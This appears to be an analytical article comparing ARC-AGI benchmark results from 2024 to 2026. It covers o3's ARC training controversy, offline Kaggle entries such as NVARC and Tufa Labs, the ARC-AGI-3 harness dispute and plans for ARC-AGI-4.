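The comparison with o1 is more doubtful, because o1 had no such tuning. A LessWrong post, *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated*, argues that o3's score should not appear beside those of untuned models without a caveat. One reply was that most advances in machine learning involve different data as well as a better method, so they would all need the same caveat. This reply is reasonable if the question is which system performs best. It is a less convincing defence of Chollet's claim that o3 had become better at adapting to unfamiliar tasks, because his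 own definition of intelligence gives less credit to a system that has had more practice.

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus accepts that OpenAI followed the rules but objects that the announcement gave viewers the impression that the model had taken the test without preparation. He writes that the missing experiment was a run of the same model without the ARC training, and he reports that Chollet agreed it would have been valuable. ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it had not tested such a version.

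If a version of o3 that had not been trained on the 300 puzzles had still scored around 76% with six attempts, the training would have added little beyond familiarity with the format. A drop to about 31%, o1's level, would have meant that most of the improvement came from that training. Training o1 on the same puzzles would also have shown whether the older model gained as much from them. Neither experiment could have ruled out indirect exposure, since the public tasks and their solutions were already online.

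### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On the same semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On ARC-AGI-2, it scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, took the lower scores as a failure to reproduce the December result.

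However, the released o3 was a different model. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had less test-time compute available, could process images, was adjusted for chat and other products, and had not been trained directly on ARC tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that it was smaller. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the drop from 76% to 53% does not show how much the ARC training had helped.

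ARC Prize also tested the released model at high effort, which might have been a closer match, but received answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. Marcus quotes Knoop as saying repeated timeouts used up a test budget of more than $50,000. The model got 82% of the 37 right, but answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first, so ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard.

The released o3's lead over o1 is the best evidence that the improvement in December was not just a result of practising on ARC puzzles. Ord gives o1's score as 30.7%, so o3 at medium effort gained 22 points without direct training on ARC, though some indirect exposure is likely. That is about half of the 45 points that o3-preview had gained in its cheaper run, and the released model cost much less to run.

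o3-preview's ability did not extend far beyond ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize estimated its ARC-AGI-2 score from tasks that the two benchmarks share. It expected about 4% from the cheaper setting and at most 15–20% from the expensive one, which would cost thousands of dollars per task. The average person in ARC Prize's own tests scored 60%.

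## How offline entries compared with frontier models, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the two tracks were level on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI announced o3. Frontier models were well ahead on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, but by the end of 2026 offline entries had closed most of that gap. These are the leading results on the grid puzzles, leaving out o3:

| Year and benchmark | System | Track | Task set | Score | Cost per task |
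|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI | Kaggle | Private | 55.5% | No published figure |
| | The ARChitects | Kaggle | Private | 53.5% | No published figure |
| | Jeremy Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Open | Semi-private | 53.6% | Up to $20 |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | Kaggle | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Open | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| | Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | Open | Semi-private | 54% | About $30 |
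| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | Kaggle | Private | 91.25% | No published figure |
| | GPT-6.2 | Open | Semi-private | 95.8% | Not in ARC Prize's results table |

The costs are not quite comparable because open-leaderboard costs are retail prices, which contribute to a company's training costs and profit, while the Kaggle figure covers only the hardware for the run.

### 2024: a draw before o3

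MindsAI was out of the running for a prize, so the ARChitects team took first place in the 2024 contest. On the open leaderboard, Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Python programs, tested them on the demonstration pairs and asked the model to revise the best ones. Each test set had 100 tasks, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. The open leaderboard did not yet have a lead, despite access to a frontier model and a much larger budget.

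The ARChitects had fine-tuned a language model to write answer grids as text. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, explain that the program then trained the model again on each test task's demonstration pairs before answering the task. This is called test-time training, and the 2025 winners used the same design.

### How NVARC won in 2025

NVARC was a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. Their system worked in four steps:

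1. Before the contest run, the team used larger open-weight models to generate new puzzles. Counting altered copies, it trained on 3.26 million examples.
2. It fine-tuned a version of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, to produce answer grids directly.
3. During the run, the program trained a small set of extra parameters on each task's demonstration pairs.
4. The adapted model searched for likely answers, then judged each one again with the puzzle rotated or reflected. It submitted the answers that still looked likely.

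Only the last two steps count toward the compute cap and the $0.20, so the $0.20 shows that NVARC was cheap to run but not that it learned efficiently.

More generated puzzles do not always help, however. Nguyen and Trinh built 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules and trained NVARC's released model on them, but this did not improve on training with official ARC tasks alone. Their puzzles may have differed too much from the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

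NVARC's small model outperformed some far larger and more expensive models, as NVIDIA wrote, but not the best ones. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 14 points higher than NVARC at 11 times the cost. Poetiq's system, which had Gemini 3 Pro check and improve its own answers, scored 30 points higher than NVARC at about 150 times the cost. Neither would have fitted within Kaggle's budget, even with internet access.

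### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, led by Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model and scored 91.25%. The research group Tufa Labs came second. GPT-6.2 leads the same benchmark on ARC Prize's results table, with 95.8%.

The gap between the tracks had shrunk from 30 points to less than five. With 120 tasks in each set, a gap that small could be due to chance or to one set being slightly harder. But Chen's system failed on about twice as many tasks as GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% in July, almost four months before the contest closed.

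It is harder to establish how Chen's system works. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline, and attributes the year's gains in general terms to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Neither Faisal's article nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names the model Chen started from, the cost of the run or the source of the training data. It is therefore unclear whether Chen used a frontier model to prepare the system, which the internet ban would not have prevented.

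Nguyen and Trinh, who submitted 189 runs on the hidden tasks, say each run could use four L4 GPUs for up to 12 hours, the same as in 2025. If ARC Prize's valuation of $50 a run still holds, Chen's system cost at most about 21 cents per task.

### Where the improvement came from

Since the hardware did not change, the rise from 24% to 91% must have come from better models, better methods or both. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments help to separate the two, because they ran three open-weight models on the same machine and the same semi-private tasks:

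| System | Score |
|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, 4 billion parameters | 28.96% |
| The same model with more training on official tasks and better scheduling | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before fine-tuning | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned and with a reworked procedure for the run | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reduced to fit the machine and with a tool for checking programs | 56.67% |

Improving the 2025 winner's method added only about four points. Replacing its model with a newer, larger one did not help at first. The large gains came when the two researchers combined newer models with much engineering work.

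Much of that engineering dealt with the time limit. Qwen3.8-27B generates tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The machine could generate about 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test grids. When Nguyen and Trinh allowed two attempts of 88,000 tokens per grid, the program ran out of time before reaching many of them and scored 18.89%. Shorter limits could force the model to answer before it finished reasoning, and in tests on public tasks, only 14 of 168 such answers were correct.

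They solved this by starting one long attempt at every grid before any second, shorter attempt. They also changed the software so that cutting off an attempt no longer required reprocessing its text, which raised attempts per hour by 38%. After each answer, the model wrote its rule as a Python program. If the program reproduced every demonstration pair, its output took priority over the grid the model had written directly.

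Together, these changes brought Qwen3.8-27B to 44.03%. ARC Prize had measured 42.4% for the same model without the time limit, at $0.45 per task. The engineering therefore mostly recovered performance lost to the cap, and the newer model determined how much could be recovered. This supports the critics' view that the contest partly tests how well teams can fit a model onto Kaggle's machines. It also supports the organisers' view that a cap leads people to find savings, since Nguyen and Trinh got similar performance for about half the price.

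Falling prices contributed, and they came from the models rather than the hardware. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task. By August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone could download, scored slightly higher at a fifth of the price.

Better open-weight models probably do not explain all of Chen's result. Before the contest closed on 2 November, the best ARC-AGI-2 score from any company other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 78.1%. Chen scored 13 points higher on a machine that may not have been able to run that model. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% in the Kaggle standings. It beat NVARC with about a fiftieth of the parameters, so methods also improved without a newer language model.

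Participation also grew, from 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in ARC Prize's 2025 results to 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries across the two Kaggle competitions of 2026.

Outside models can help with preparation, but they made little difference for Nguyen and Trinh. They added 452 examples of reasoning by other models, including DeepSeek's, to a training set that also contained more of Qwen's own solutions. The resulting model solved 44 of 172 public test grids, while the version trained only on Qwen's correct reasoning solved 51. This is one team's experience, and Chen's may have been different.

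### AlexNot and extreme efficiency

The cheapest notable result of 2026 came from AlexNot, a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network. It searches for a short program that describes the demonstration pairs, and hand-written pattern detectors guide which operations it tries. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%), using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task, less than one five-thousandth of NVARC's.

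AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on Kaggle's hardware, so the compute budget is not what limits it. Using little compute does not make it an efficient learner in Chollet's sense, because its developers supplied much of the knowledge it relies on.

Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. They take this as evidence that the combination beats either part alone, but their single score could be a lucky run. Nguyen and Trinh averaged 28.96% with NVARC's released model, and found that scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC configuration had a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

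### Offline entries on ARC-AGI-3

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-3 applies a quadratic penalty when a system needs more actions than the human baseline for a level. If the baseline is 20 actions and a system takes 40, it gets a quarter of the credit for that level. A score of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

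Offline entries scored very low at first. Tufa Labs won the interim prize in June with a system built on Qwen 3.6 27B, and *Transforming Integer Grids* gives a score of 1.21% for an offline entry using that model. An entry built on the newer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 16.53%. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes a different approach, a model that was trained to predict what each action would do and kept training during play, which scored 0.20%.

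Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize's account of the June entry, the team credited its progress to better base models and image processing, and said that hand-made tools had made the model worse. But better models alone are unlikely to explain the final score, because no model from outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scores above 10.05% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's results table. Unless Tufa Labs had an open-weight model far better than those outside models, most of the difference must have come from its software or training.

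### OpenAI's objection to the standard harness

Frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend heavily on the software used to run them. In July 2026, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's standard harness was holding GPT-5.6 Sol back. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

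OpenAI ran the public games again with the reasoning kept and older history summarised instead of deleted. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that the higher score was closer to what users would get, because its products used these settings.

ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet then ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every API customer. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons between companies less fair, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

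By September, ARC Prize was publishing results both ways, and it called the harness that keeps a model's reasoning a provider adapter. These are the main results on the semi-private games:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
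| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI was right that the harness mattered. The choice of harness also changes the ranking, because Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's higher score had cost far more, but on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's better runs were generally cheaper because the model finished the games in fewer actions. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's medium reasoning setting cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%. The high cost there reflected the model's difficulty with the games, rather than a company spending more to get a better score.

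### Why 72.56% does not beat 70.3%

Tufa Labs' 72.56% is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, but this does not show that the offline system plays better. Kaggle entrants are allowed to design their software specifically for ARC-AGI-3, while Chollet's rule forbids this for frontier models on the verified leaderboard. Tufa Labs' June entry let the model write and run Python code during play and view the board as an image, as text or in zoomed-in sections. Much like the standard harness, it deleted the oldest messages, but the model could work with the game state as Python variables.

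Frontier models do much better when developers are free to build such software for them. NVIDIA (2026) reports raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% with an agent system called AVO. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had two Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games. When a game scored below 80, they replayed it with the second model and kept the better result, which raised the overall score somewhat.

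Public scores are also an unreliable guide to hidden ones. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

The budgets differ more than the scores. A Kaggle entry has nine hours on one graphics card to play 110 hidden games, or about five minutes per game. Renting that card for nine hours probably costs tens of dollars, whereas ARC Prize reported costs of $19,000 to $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's two headline runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is the better evidence of what AI can do in these games, and Tufa Labs' score shows how much of that is possible on a single card.

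### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.
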